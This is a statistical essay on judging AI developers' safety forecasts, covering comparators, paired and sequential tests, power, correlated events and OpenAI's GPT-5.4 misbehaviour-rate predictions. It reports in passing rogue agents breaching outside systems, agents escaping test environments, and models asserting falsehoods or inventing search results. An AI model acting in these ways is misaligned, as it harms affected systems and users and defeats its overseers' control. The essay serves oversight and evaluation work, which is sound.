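An AI forecasting system would cost little to run and could answer every question a developer does. Its usefulness as a comparator depends on how far its recent forecasting success carries over to safety events.

There is now strong evidence that bots have improved at forecasting ordinary questions. Metaculus regularly sets ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots trailed by 20 points a question. Wilson (2026) reports a gap of 1.25 points for spring 2026 in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, and 0.26 points for the summer, with a p-value of 0.935, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The two teams may still differ, because the summer figures imply a 95% interval of roughly six points either way. But the summer interval lies entirely below the one for the second quarter of 2025, which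 *AI forecasting in 2026* gives as 11 to 29 points in the professionals' favour.

An AI won another contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, for the first time in September 2026, and AIs also took second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that AIs are close to human performance but likens such results to exhibition matches. Retrospective tests are less trustworthy because, as *AI forecasting in 2026* warns, information about the answers often leaks in when researchers put already resolved questions to a language model.

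ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, avoids that problem by asking about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems had probably matched superforecasters. Epoch AI explains that the questions come either from prediction markets or from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. On the market questions, forecasters can see the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined the 527 forecasters tested by August and found none that had beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. Parity on these questions may therefore partly reflect that everyone starts from the same good estimate. A developer's safety question will usually have no market price.

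Safety forecasts also differ from ordinary questions in ways that matter when the forecaster is an AI system. Many are conditional, for example on the release of a model. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts the blog consulted expected current systems to be better but still behind top superforecasters. According to the same post, both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts see these errors as correlated and count them as one large miss, while others suspect that starting from historical base rates works badly in this field.

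Rare events are the biggest gap in the evidence. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the resolved questions lean towards short horizons and databases. Good results on those questions are weak evidence that a system can tell a 0.5% risk of a security incident from a 3% one. FutureSearch's airstrike forecast also shows how a system can misjudge the severity threshold. An AI system is therefore worth adding alongside a constant and a panel, but the evidence doesn't yet justify replacing them with it. The evaluator should record the system's exact version and instructions, run it on the day the developer submits its forecasts, and avoid a system that the developer built.

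### Three paired tests

A lead of 1.00 could easily be luck. To estimate how easily, an evaluator can subtract the developer's log loss from the comparator's on each question and test whether the differences tend to be above zero. This is called a paired test because it keeps the two forecasts for each question together. In the record, the differences range from −1.10, for the event given 5%, to +1.39, for the event given 60%, and average 0.083.

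The sign-flip test, which OpenAI used on its own predictions, keeps the sizes of the differences and varies their signs. Twelve differences have 4,096 possible combinations of plus and minus. The total is at least 1.00 in 1,082 of them, so the one-sided p-value is 26%. The two largest differences are both positive in a quarter of the combinations, and the total is above 1.00 in all of those, so these two differences account for nearly all of the p-value.

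The calculation is exact at any sample size, but it can't give a p-value below 5% with fewer than five questions, because four questions allow only 16 combinations. It also relies on the strong assumption that, if neither forecaster is better, a difference of any given size is as likely to favour one as the other.

The Diebold–Mariano test divides the average difference by its estimated standard error. In long records the result follows a bell curve if the pattern of differences is stable over time. In short records the test finds too many false winners, so Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed multiplying the statistic by

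√((*n* + 1 − 2*h* + *h*(*h* − 1)/*n*)/*n*)

and looking it up in the *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for more extreme results. Here *n* is the number of forecasts and *h* is how many periods ahead each one looks. If each question resolves before the next forecast, *h* is 1 and the corrected test is the ordinary paired *t*-test. For the record, the statistic falls from 0.55 to 0.53 and the p-value rises from 29% to 30%.

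The correction matters more when forecasts overlap. If a developer forecasts every quarter whether an event will happen in the next four quarters, *h* is 4, and with twelve forecasts the multiplier is 0.71. The standard error also has to account for the correlation between neighbouring differences, and twelve observations are too few to estimate that correlation precisely.

The bootstrap uses the twelve questions to represent all the questions the evaluator might have asked. A computer draws twelve of them at random, with replacement, adds up the differences and repeats this thousands of times. About 30% of the draws favour the comparator, and the middle 95% of the totals run from about −2.5 to 4.7. As likelihood ratios, these limits are 12 to 1 for the comparator and about 110 to 1 for the developer. Having so few questions is a problem because the one given 60% is missing from 35% of the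 draws and appears two or more times in many others. If several questions concern the same model, the evaluator should draw them as a group, which leaves even fewer separate units.

The lead is unremarkable by all three methods. The methods can also all give the same wrong result, and this happens with safety records. Suppose the developer forecasts 5% and the comparator 15% on each of twelve questions, and the true chance is 9.2% each time, which gives the two the same expected log loss. The developer's log loss is 0.11 lower than the comparator's when nothing happens and 1.10 higher when an event occurs, so the differences are far from symmetric. In 31% of such records there are no events, and the developer scores better on every question.

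| Method | Result on the twelve-forecast record | Result on twelve questions with no events |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-flip test | *p* = 26% | *p* = 0.02% |
| Diebold–Mariano test, corrected | *p* = 30% | Impossible to compute, as the standard error is zero |
| Bootstrap | 30% of draws favour the comparator | No draws favour the comparator |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.7 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |

An evaluator using the sign-flip test would therefore declare the developer the better forecaster in nearly a third of cases where the two are equally good. The differences vary a little more in a real record, but the problem remains. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because it uses the stated probabilities to calculate how surprising a quiet year is, and twelve questions passing without an event is not very surprising at 15% each.

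For the Brier score, MacKay offers a rough check that also works for a quiet record. The standard deviation of the difference between two mean scores can't exceed the root-mean-square gap between the two sets of forecasts, divided by √*n*. In the twelve-forecast record, the gap is 0.158, so the standard deviation is at most 0.046. The developer's mean Brier score is better by 0.042, which is less than that maximum. On the twelve quiet questions, it is better by 0.020, and the maximum is 0.029.

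### Checking the record after every outcome

People monitoring a developer won't want to wait years to look at the results, but checking repeatedly causes false alarms, as it does in calibration tests. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, compared two equally good forecasters over 600 questions with a *t*-test at the 5% level. When they also checked after 150, 300 and 450 questions and stopped at the first significant result, they found a significant difference 12% of the time.

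The likelihood ratio allows as many checks as the evaluator likes. Suppose the comparator's 15% is right for the next question and the developer says *p*. The ratio will be multiplied by *p*/0.15 with probability 15%, and by (1 − *p*)/0.85 with probability 85%. On average the factor is

0.15 × *p*/0.15 + 0.85 × (1 − *p*)/0.85 = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

The ratio therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, and no rule for when to stop can raise its expected value above 1. Ville's inequality follows: if the comparator's probabilities are right, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the series lasts and however often anyone looks. If the chance were higher, stopping as soon as the ratio reached 20 would give it an expected value above 1.

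In the twelve-forecast record, the ratio ended at 2.7. Even if all the outcomes that favoured the developer had come first, the ratio would have peaked at 10.5, so the evaluator would never have had grounds to stop.

A ratio of 20 would count against the comparator's probabilities, but this would show little, because nobody thinks that twelve different safety events all have a chance of exactly 15%. Henzi and Ziegel provide a sequential test of a more useful claim, that the comparator's forecast is at least as good as the developer's on every question. When the comparator's forecast is 15% and the developer's is 5%, this claim is true under log loss as long as the real chance is at least 9.2%. The test therefore compares the developer's 5% with 9.2% instead of 15%. Each non-event multiplies the running total by 0.95/0.908, or 1.05, and each event multiplies it by 0.05/0.092, or 0.54. Over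 the whole record, the total is 1.2, and rejecting the claim would again require 20.

The claim that the developer was never better than the other forecaster is easy to refute in principle, because it is false if the developer was better on a single question. For two unrelated forecasters, Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, think it is better to ask which is ahead on average. They construct a confidence interval for the average difference in score that stays valid however often the evaluator updates it. The interval doesn't assume that the world is stable, but it does require a bounded score, such as the Brier score, or log loss if the evaluator limits how close forecasts can be to 0 or 1.

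All these guarantees reduce statistical power, and Choe and Ramdas's method can lose a lot of it. They compared the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. The odds were better on average, but it took about 10,000 games for the interval to exclude zero and keep excluding it. Two good baseball forecasters differ very little, so a poor safety forecaster might be detectable with fewer outcomes, but a dozen would still be too few.

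The running ratio can also mislead because "yes" answers settle before "no" answers. Suppose a developer says 60% where the comparator says 15%. If the event happens in March, the ratio quadruples at once. If it never happens, the ratio is multiplied by 0.47, but only after the year ends. An evaluator who checks the ratio before then would see the developer's successes but not its failures, so the comparison would no longer be fair. The evaluator should therefore wait until the resolution date and update the ratio for the whole batch of questions together.

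Overlapping forecast periods are a problem here too, so Henzi and Ziegel split the forecasts into series in which no periods overlap, multiply the factors within each series and average the products. In their simulations, this weakened the test further.

### When the forecasters answered different questions

Suppose an outside panel gave the same probabilities as the developer on eleven questions but skipped the twelfth, about an event that the developer gave 5% and that then occurred. The panel's mean log loss over its eleven questions is 0.287, while the developer's over all twelve is 0.513. The panel appears to be a much better forecaster only because it skipped that question.

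The selection of questions alone can change even a single forecaster's score. Metaculus's community scored 0.207 on all 64 of its AI questions, but critics had earlier calculated 0.237 from a subset.

The first remedy is to score only the questions that both forecasters answered, which correctly gives a tie in the example. This works well if the gaps are accidental, but a forecaster who is free to skip questions can avoid those on which the other has an advantage, and will then look better than it should in the comparison. The evaluator should at least publish the number of skipped questions and the outcome of each.

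If the evaluator can set the rule in advance, it is better to fill each gap with a default forecast, such as the constant comparator's 15%, and score the forecaster on that. Because log loss is proper, forecasters who state what they believe can expect to score at least as well as the default, so they have no reason to skip a question. The same default should apply when a developer withdraws a forecast, because it may have learned something since lodging it. If a condition fails and the evaluator cancels the question, the question should be removed from both records.

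Two forecasters who answer at different times are also, in effect, answering different questions. If a developer gives its probability for a calendar year in January and a panel gives its own for the same year in October, the panel has nine months of news that the developer lacked.

Sometimes the two forecasters have no questions in common. The human scores on ForecastBench come from 2024, while the newer AI systems have been answering newer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them using a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with people as they performed in 2024, and that the extrapolation grows less reliable every month. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Any such method has to estimate how hard each question was, which takes many forecasters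 and many questions. With two forecasters and a dozen safety events, the only safe course is to have both answer the same questions from the start.

### Winners by luck

If a regulator ranks a whole field of developers, panels and AI systems, the one at the top is quite likely not the best forecaster. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated contests in which 300 contestants gave probabilities for 100 events, with typical errors spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The most accurate contestants never won, and the winner was most likely to be someone ranked around 100th in true ability.

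This happens even though the more accurate of two forecasters usually wins. In the same model, a contestant with a typical error of 10 points beats one with an error of 15 points about 78% of the time. But the best forecasters all give nearly the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. The less accurate ones err in different directions, and with so many of them, some will happen to err towards what occurred. Aldous gives the example of 100 events that each have a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster scores exactly 25 in total squared error. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random scores 26 on average but has about a 15% chance of scoring below 25. Among 300 such people, the winning score would be around 23.

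The result depends on the setup. When Aldous made even the best contestants wrong by 10 or 15 points, the better forecasters were more likely to win, though they won less often than one might expect. He also assumed that contestants err independently, but people who read the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction. MacKay had a similar experience in a smaller contest, run by his university department for the 2010 World Cup. He won with a mean score 0.002 better than that of the runner-up, who had been copying bookmakers' odds. By his own rule of thumb, a convincing margin would have been 0.02, and he concludes that he was probably lucky.

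When events are rare, luck tends to favour the forecaster who most underestimates the risk. If twelve independent safety events each have a true probability of 10%, there is a 28% chance that none of them will happen, in which case the forecaster who gave the lowest probabilities will score best.

An evaluator who uses several comparators can at least raise the required likelihood ratio in proportion to their number. With ten comparators, the chance that at least one ratio reaches 20 by luck could be as high as 50%. Requiring a ratio of 200 against any single comparator brings that maximum back to 5%.

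## How many forecasts a firm verdict needs

Every test so far on the twelve-forecast record has been inconclusive. An evaluator can calculate how many forecasts a firmer verdict would need, even before the developer makes any of them. The calculation uses the power of a test, which is its chance of detecting a fault of a given size if that fault exists.

Suppose a developer gives a 5% probability to each of twenty independent safety events, and the true chance of each is 15%. If 5% were right, three or more events would happen 7.5% of the time, and four or more 1.6% of the time. An evaluator who accepts false alarms at most 5% of the time therefore needs at least four events to reject the forecasts. When the true chance is 15%, four or more events happen only 35% of the time, so the evaluator will miss this threefold understatement of risk about two times in three. If the true chance were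 10%, the evaluator would reject the forecasts only 13% of the time.

The twelve-forecast record is weaker still. The count test would have rejected those forecasts as too low only if at least five of the events had happened. If the true odds of every event had been double the stated odds, that would have occurred 9% of the time. The developer would therefore have passed 91% of the time if it had stated half the true odds and 99% of the time if its stated odds had been correct, so its pass is almost no evidence that it didn't understate the odds by half.

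### How the number grows as events get rarer

Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%. If *p* is the stated probability and *q* the true one, the normal approximation for the number of forecasts needed is

*n* = ((1.645√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842√(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*q* − *p*))².

The two constants are the points on the bell curve with 5% and 20% of the area beyond them. If a developer forecasts 5% and the true rate is 15%, the formula gives 43 forecasts, but the exact power with that many is only 64%.

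| Stated | True | Forecasts needed, normal approximation | Exact power with that many | Forecasts needed, exact | Events needed to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 21 | 64% | 29 | 2 |
| 5% | 15% | 43 | 64% | 52 | 6 |
| 20% | 40% | 29 | 79% | 35 | 12 |
| 5% | 10% | 149 | 74% | 169 | 14 |
| 1% | 2% | 792 | 71% | 905 | 15 |

A few extra forecasts can reduce the test's power, because the number of events needed to reject must be a whole number. With 52 forecasts of 5%, six events are enough to reject, and the test has 81% power if the true rate is 15%. With 54 forecasts, it takes seven events, and the power drops to 72%. It therefore helps to calculate the exact power for the planned number of forecasts and for a few more or fewer.

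The last three rows all describe a developer who understates its risks by half. The number of forecasts rises from 35 to 905, but the number of events implied by the developer's own forecasts stays between seven and nine. So if the probabilities in a planned record add up to less than about seven, the record probably can't expose a twofold error. Those in the twelve-forecast record add up to 1.79. A developer who made twelve 1% forecasts a year would need about 75 years to make 905.

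Gross errors are much easier to catch. If a developer says 1% and the truth is 10%, two events in 29 forecasts are enough.

A better test of the same outcomes wouldn't reduce these numbers. Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, cite Neyman and Pearson's 1933 result that the likelihood is the best tool for telling a wrong forecast from the truth. When every forecast is the same, the likelihood ratio depends only on how many events happened, so the count test already uses all the information in the outcomes. Marcotte and colleagues also measured the power of five common scores against 19 kinds of forecasting error and found that the scores generally missed some basic errors at realistic sample sizes.

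Log loss gives nearly the same numbers. If a developer says 5% when the true probability is 15%, their log loss is on average 0.070 higher per forecast than that of someone who states the true probability (this difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence). A likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 corresponds to a total difference of ln 20, or 3.00, so reaching it takes about 3.00/0.070, or 43 forecasts. The same calculation gives 145 forecasts when the developer says 5% and the truth is 10%, and 765 when the developer says 1% and the truth is 2%.

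These figures are averages, and bad luck can delay the verdict. After 43 forecasts, the ratio would be 20 or more only 47% of the time. The figures also assume a comparator who knows the true probabilities. No real comparator does, so the developer's miscalibration would take longer to show in practice.

### Why a significant result exaggerates the fault

When a weak test finds a fault, it makes the fault look bigger than it is. With twenty forecasts of 5%, the evaluator can reject the forecasts only if at least four events occur, an observed rate of 20% or more. If the true chance is 10%, every record that leads to rejection overstates it at least twofold, and the average rate in those records is 22%. An evaluator who treated that average as the true chance would report that the developer had understated its risks more than fourfold, when it had understated them twofold.

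The exaggeration fades as power increases. With 169 forecasts and a true chance of 10%, the average rate among the significant records is 10.8%.

Weak tests also raise the share of significant results that are false. Suppose one developer in ten forecasts 5% when the true risk is 15%, and the other nine are exactly right. If each makes twenty forecasts, about 29% of the significant results will concern developers whose forecasts were right. An evaluator who gets a significant result from a short record should therefore publish it with an interval for the ratio of true to stated risk. A headline such as "four times worse than forecast" will probably not hold after twenty more forecasts.

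### Checking the power before seeing the data

Seismologists have the same shortage of events, and Serafini and colleagues studied how it affects comparisons between two forecasts. They simulated earthquakes so that they knew the true probabilities. They used 10,000 bins, each covering a range of space, time and magnitude. One forecast gives every bin a 0.1% chance of containing at least one earthquake, and the other gives a third of that. They calculated a confidence interval for the difference in average score and preferred a forecast only if the interval excluded zero.

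With log loss, preferring the higher forecast requires more than 11 active bins, and preferring the lower one requires fewer than two. The higher forecast predicts ten active bins and the lower one about 3.3, so the usual result is no preference.

| True chance per bin | Score | Prefers the true forecast | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Log loss | 30% | 70% |
| 0.1% | Brier | 21% | 79% |
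| 0.033% | Log loss | 15% | 85% |
| 0.033% | Brier | 15% | 85% |

The two scores almost never indicated that the wrong forecast was better. But 10,000 outcomes usually weren't enough to distinguish between forecasts that differed by a factor of three, because so few of the outcomes were earthquakes.

Serafini and colleagues summarise such results with the probability that a score will favour one forecast or the other. This probability rises with the number of bins and is lowest when the truth lies between the two forecasts. A high probability is not enough to recommend a score, because the evaluator also has to check how often the score would favour the right forecast. Serafini and colleagues also tested an improper gambling score which, when the higher forecast was true, favoured the lower one a third of the time and practically never favoured the higher one.

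They recommend doing this before looking at the observations, to see whether the expected amount of data could distinguish the forecasts. In the twelve-forecast record, if every one of the developer's probabilities were exactly right, its expected lead in log loss over the constant comparator of 15% would be 1.00. A ratio of 20 to 1 needs a lead of 3.00, so the evaluator could have known from the start that the comparison would take about 36 questions of the same kind. Just over half of the expected lead comes from the single question at 60%, so adding a few more questions like it would help more than adding many about unlikely events.

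### Events that share a cause

All these numbers assume independent events, but safety events may cluster, as earthquakes do.

Suppose the twelve forecasts concern three models, with four forecasts on each, and that the outcomes for the same model have a correlation of 0.5. For events with a 5% chance, that means that once one has happened, the chance of any other in the same group is 52.5%. The effective number of forecasts is the number of independent ones that would carry as much information. For *n* forecasts in groups of *m*, with correlation *ρ* inside each group and none between groups, it is

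*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

Here the 12 forecasts are equivalent to 12/2.5, or 4.8, independent ones. Asking more questions about the same three models would help very little, because at this correlation each model can never count for more than two independent forecasts, which limits the total to six. Adding a fourth model would help more than asking a hundred extra questions about the first three.

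Ignoring the correlation also produces false alarms. Suppose a developer makes twenty forecasts of 5%, in five groups of four, and each event's true probability is 5%. Half the time, the events in a group either all happen or all fail to happen; otherwise they are independent. This gives a correlation of 0.5 within each group and raises the chance of four or more events from 1.6% to 12%. To keep the power in the table, the evaluator would need 130 forecasts instead of 52.

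Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached outside systems during the year. Incidents at four companies may amount to fewer than four separate outcomes. Two developers can hire the same contractor to test their models, and if one mistake in the contractor's setup let both companies' agents out, the two incidents would be closer to one outcome than to two. Discoveries can also share a cause. For example, events at OpenAI led Anthropic to find old incidents of its own.

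Forecasters' mistakes can be connected in the same way, and the repeated underestimates of AI progress in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* may be an example. Five independent events with a 5% chance each would all happen about once in three million tries, but if they had a single cause, they could all happen one time in twenty.

A dozen outcomes are too few to estimate the correlation between them. The evaluator can instead group the forecasts by model, contractor or safeguard when the developer registers them, and later report the result under several assumed correlations within groups. If the verdict changes between correlations of 0.1 and 0.5, the record doesn't support a firm verdict.

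### Ways to get more evidence, and what they cost

The most effective remedy is to ask about milder events, because they are more common. Detecting a twofold error takes 905 forecasts at a probability of 1% but only 35 at 20%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the experts' median probability was 62% for a major AI harm event by 2050 but only about 2% for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Evaluators can check the larger figure against outcomes much sooner, but this won't test the experts' reasons for rating the catastrophe, which worries people most, about thirty times less likely.

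Near misses are even more common. For example, an agent might get out of its test environment but do no damage because someone notices in time. The probability of an incident is the probability of a near miss times the chance that a near miss turns into an incident. If a developer puts these at 30% and 10%, it is forecasting a 3% risk of an incident. Evaluators could tell from a year or two of near misses whether the 30% was about right, but they couldn't test the 10% until several near misses had turned into incidents. Near misses are also easy to overlook or reclassify. No law defines them as carefully as it defines reportable incidents, so the developer has to define them in the forecast.

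Splitting forecasts into shorter periods adds little power, because it hardly changes the number of events. A 5% risk over a year is the same as a risk of about 0.43% in each month. Replacing twenty yearly forecasts with 240 monthly ones raises the power to detect a true yearly risk of 15% from 35% to 40%, and that gain comes only from counting a second event in the same year.

Monthly forecasts are still useful if the risk changes during the year. A developer that correctly raises its forecast for the month of a big release shows that it can tell riskier months from safer ones, which a single yearly forecast can't show. An evaluator also gets the first results sooner. But forecasts for neighbouring months usually depend on the same model and safeguards, so they belong in one group.

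The remaining option is to pool forecasts from several developers. If five developers each make twelve forecasts of 5%, and all five understate their risks threefold, a test on all 60 forecasts has a power of 82%. Pooling would be a sound way to find out whether the industry as a whole is too optimistic, but it is a bad way to find one careless company. If only one of the five understates its risks threefold and the other four are right, the pooled test rejects calibration 12% of the time, while a test on that company's twelve forecasts alone would do so 26% of the time. Pooling also requires common definitions of the events, and a shared contractor or flaw reduces the effective number of forecasts.

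Each of these remedies has drawbacks, but they can be combined. A sensible first programme would mostly use forecasts of mild events, with stated probabilities between 10% and 40%, spread over as many separate models and causes as possible. It would also include a few forecasts of severe events. The evaluator should score these mainly to catch gross errors, and say so in advance.

### Can anyone measure skill at forecasting catastrophes?

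Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no remedy works for the worst outcomes. They accept that track records are valuable in geopolitics, but say that nobody can build one for human extinction because nothing similar has happened before, the event is very rare if it happens at all, and the wait is too long.

Narayanan and Kapoor support the claim about rarity with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Both know every true probability. F always states it, and G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G says 1% even when the chance is one in a million. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better score with log loss, and a trillion with the Brier score.

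The argument runs as follows. Let *ε* be G's minimum of 0.01.

- F and G differ only on the share *ε* of questions where the true chance is below *ε*.
- On those questions, G's expected score is worse by roughly *ε* under log loss and *ε*² under the Brier score.
- Averaged over all the questions, the gap is therefore about *ε*², or 0.0001, for log loss and *ε*³, or 0.000001, for the Brier score.
- Luck gives each question's score a variance of about 0.1, so after *N* questions the noise in the average is about √(0.1/*N*).
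- The noise falls below the gap only when *N* is on the order of 1/*ε*⁴ for log loss, which is 10⁸, and 1/*ε*⁶ for the Brier score, which is 10¹².

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. If we include the constants that the derivation omits, the figure for log loss is nearer two billion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a systematic overestimate of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

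Most of the difficulty comes from giving F and G different questions, so that conclusion is too strong. If they answer the same questions, chance affects their scores equally wherever their forecasts agree, which is 99% of the time. F then needs roughly 110,000 questions under log loss, or about 1,100 if the evaluator asks only about events with a true chance below 1%. The gap between 1% and one in a million would take even fewer questions to detect. Each time nothing happens, the likelihood ratio moves about 1% in favour of the lower forecast, so it reaches 20 to 1 after 300 questions with no event. This is a lot of evidence, but collecting it is not absurd for minor security failures across many companies.

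Extinction can't supply 300 questions, and nobody could score even one afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If the lower figure were right, it would take about 160 independent worlds, each observed until 2100, for the evidence to favor it over the higher figure by 20 to 1. Their argument therefore holds for extinction, the event they care about, though it fails as a general claim about rare events.

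One proposed way to avoid the long wait is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. It did as well as ordinary scoring in a study of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it doesn't overcome the rarity of the event or the lack of precedents, and that forecasters could stay close to medians already published. Another problem for an evaluator is that a group can agree closely on a wrong number.

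### From small harms to large ones

If nobody can score forecasts of catastrophe, evaluators can score forecasts of smaller harms and hope that skill carries over. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which makes this possible. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes how four leading AI models forecast harms of graded severity for AIRO, over periods from six months to the end of the century. The harms include epidemics, cyber incidents and misbehaviour by AI systems. A harm can reach a given level through deaths or through equivalent illness or economic damage. For example, one level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in economic damage.

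The four models' median forecast for an AI-caused global catastrophe, at the top of the scale, was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. The columnist Tim Harford points out that losses at the bottom of the scale are small enough for people to observe and "might well tell us something about larger risks". He is implicitly replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had themselves endorsed forecasts of AI milestones as a fair test of skill.

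The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) will produce far more forecasts than independent outcomes. The system runs every week, so a year of forecasts about one event gives 52 probabilities but only one outcome. Outcomes at different severity levels aren't independent either, because a loss of $220 billion also crosses every lower threshold. Two of the four models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so their mistakes may be related.

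Skill at forecasting small harms can carry over to large ones only if the two have something in common. Asteroids are the best case. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones because the same physics governs both. An evaluator could try this with AI incidents by fitting a power law, in which the share of incidents above a given size falls by a constant factor each time the size goes up tenfold. Suppose 50 incidents each cost at least $1 million, and the best fit is that one in ten of them costs at least $10 million. The chance that such an incident costs at least $1 billion is then one in 1,000. But with only 50 incidents, the 95% interval runs from about one in 150 to one in 6,800, assuming the power law holds.

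It may well not hold, because large harms can have different causes from smaller ones. Many of the 2026 incidents involved agents that broke into computer systems. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the Harvard study that Harvard Gazette covered, expects a very large AI-enabled terrorist attack to involve either a poorly safeguarded commercial model or one that anybody can download. A developer could forecast its agents' break-ins accurately for years and learn nothing about the risk of such an attack. An evaluator should therefore keep a separate severity scale for each cause and extrapolate only within each scale.

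The evidence on whether forecasting skill carries over is indirect and not encouraging. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated the progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. This shows that an excellent record in one field can be a poor guide to forecasts in another, though skill might still carry over from small harms to large ones within the same field.

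An evaluator can test the forecasts directly, one severity level at a time, by checking whether the developer correctly predicted what share of the harms that cross one level also cross the next. This test also needs many events. If the developer predicts one in ten and the true share is one in five, the evaluator needs 78 harms at the lower level to detect the error with 80% power. Testing the step after that would take many more harms at the lower level, because most of them never reach the next one.

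Until such data exist, the evaluator has to assume how closely errors on small and large harms are related, and the conclusions depend heavily on that assumption. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks a developer's forecasts of large harms could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and a very long record then shows that its forecasts of small harms are exactly right. If errors on the two have a correlation of 0.9 on a logarithmic scale, the factor of ten shrinks to 2.7. If the correlation is 0.5, it shrinks only to 7.3. A bad record is also limited evidence about large harms. If the correlation is 0.5 and errors vary equally widely at both levels, the evaluator should presume that a developer who understates small harms threefold understates large ones by a factor of about 1.7.

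## A real test: OpenAI's registered predictions for GPT-5.4

In March and April 2026, OpenAI registered predictions of how often its model GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release, and it later published their scores. It predicted rates rather than discrete safety events. For example, it predicted that about 127 of every 100,000 replies would present something as true when the model's reasoning indicated that it wasn't.

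Good scores on such predictions would be weak evidence that OpenAI can forecast a reportable incident. But almost the same procedure would work for event forecasts, which also need a dated registration, a scoring rule chosen in advance, a comparator and a paired test. Event forecasts also have too few independent outcomes, as OpenAI's predictions did even though it had about 700,000 real conversations to check them against.

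### From old conversations to forecasts

To make the predictions, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply to a random sample of conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2, the previous model. GPT-5 Thinking then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content or harm to vulnerable users, such as hate, unsafe advice about suicide and reinforcing delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. The forecast for each category was the share of replies that GPT-5 Thinking flagged for it.

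After the release, the same grader applied the same instructions to real conversations from 12 to 26 March. If the grader misses half of the cases, the predicted and observed rates both fall by half, so their ratio doesn't change. But the observed rate is how often the grader flagged misbehavior, which may differ from how often the model misbehaved.

The data came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The predictions therefore didn't cover the kind of agent that broke into outside systems later in the year.

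OpenAI had already used early estimates of this kind when it released the model. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document released with it, estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, which implies 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. OpenAI used the estimates mainly to look for large increases in misbehaviour, which it would have investigated further.

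### How the team scored a rate

Let *p* be the predicted rate for a category and *y* the observed rate. The score is

−*y* ln *p* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*).

This is the mean log loss of a forecaster who gives every reply the same probability *p* of containing the fault, so it is a proper score.

The team added half a case to the count and one reply to the total so that categories with no cases in the simulation would not get a forecast of zero. The forecast for *K* cases in *N* replies was therefore (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1). With no cases in 200,000 replies, the forecast is 0.25 per 100,000, and the score stays proper.

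The team chose two baselines to compare its predictions against. The first assumed that the rate measured for GPT-5.2 would not change. The second was based on OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use prompts that have led earlier models to misbehave. Models fail far more often on these adversarial prompts than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4, for example, failed 21% of the harassment prompts, but the grader found harassment in only 0.06% of real replies. To estimate the rate in ordinary use from the test results, the team fitted a straight line for each category, on logarithmic scales, to the results for three earlier models. Three points provide little check on the fit, because a line has two unknowns. Only nine of the 20 categories had a suitable set of prompts.

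The team registered three claims. The main one was that the simulation would have a lower mean log loss than the previous model's rate. Another was that it would beat the estimates from adversarial prompts. The team tested both with a one-sided sign-flip test, the exact paired test described earlier, on the differences between categories. The remaining claim was that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear above a certain rate.

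#### One category recomputed

The category called Fabricated Facts made the largest difference to the main comparison. The simulation predicted 127.2 cases per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.2 had 267.7, and the observed rate for GPT-5.4 was 322.3. The simulation's log loss is

0.003223 × 6.667 + 0.996777 × 0.001273 = 0.02276,

where 6.667 is −ln(0.001272). The same calculation for the previous rate gives 0.02176.

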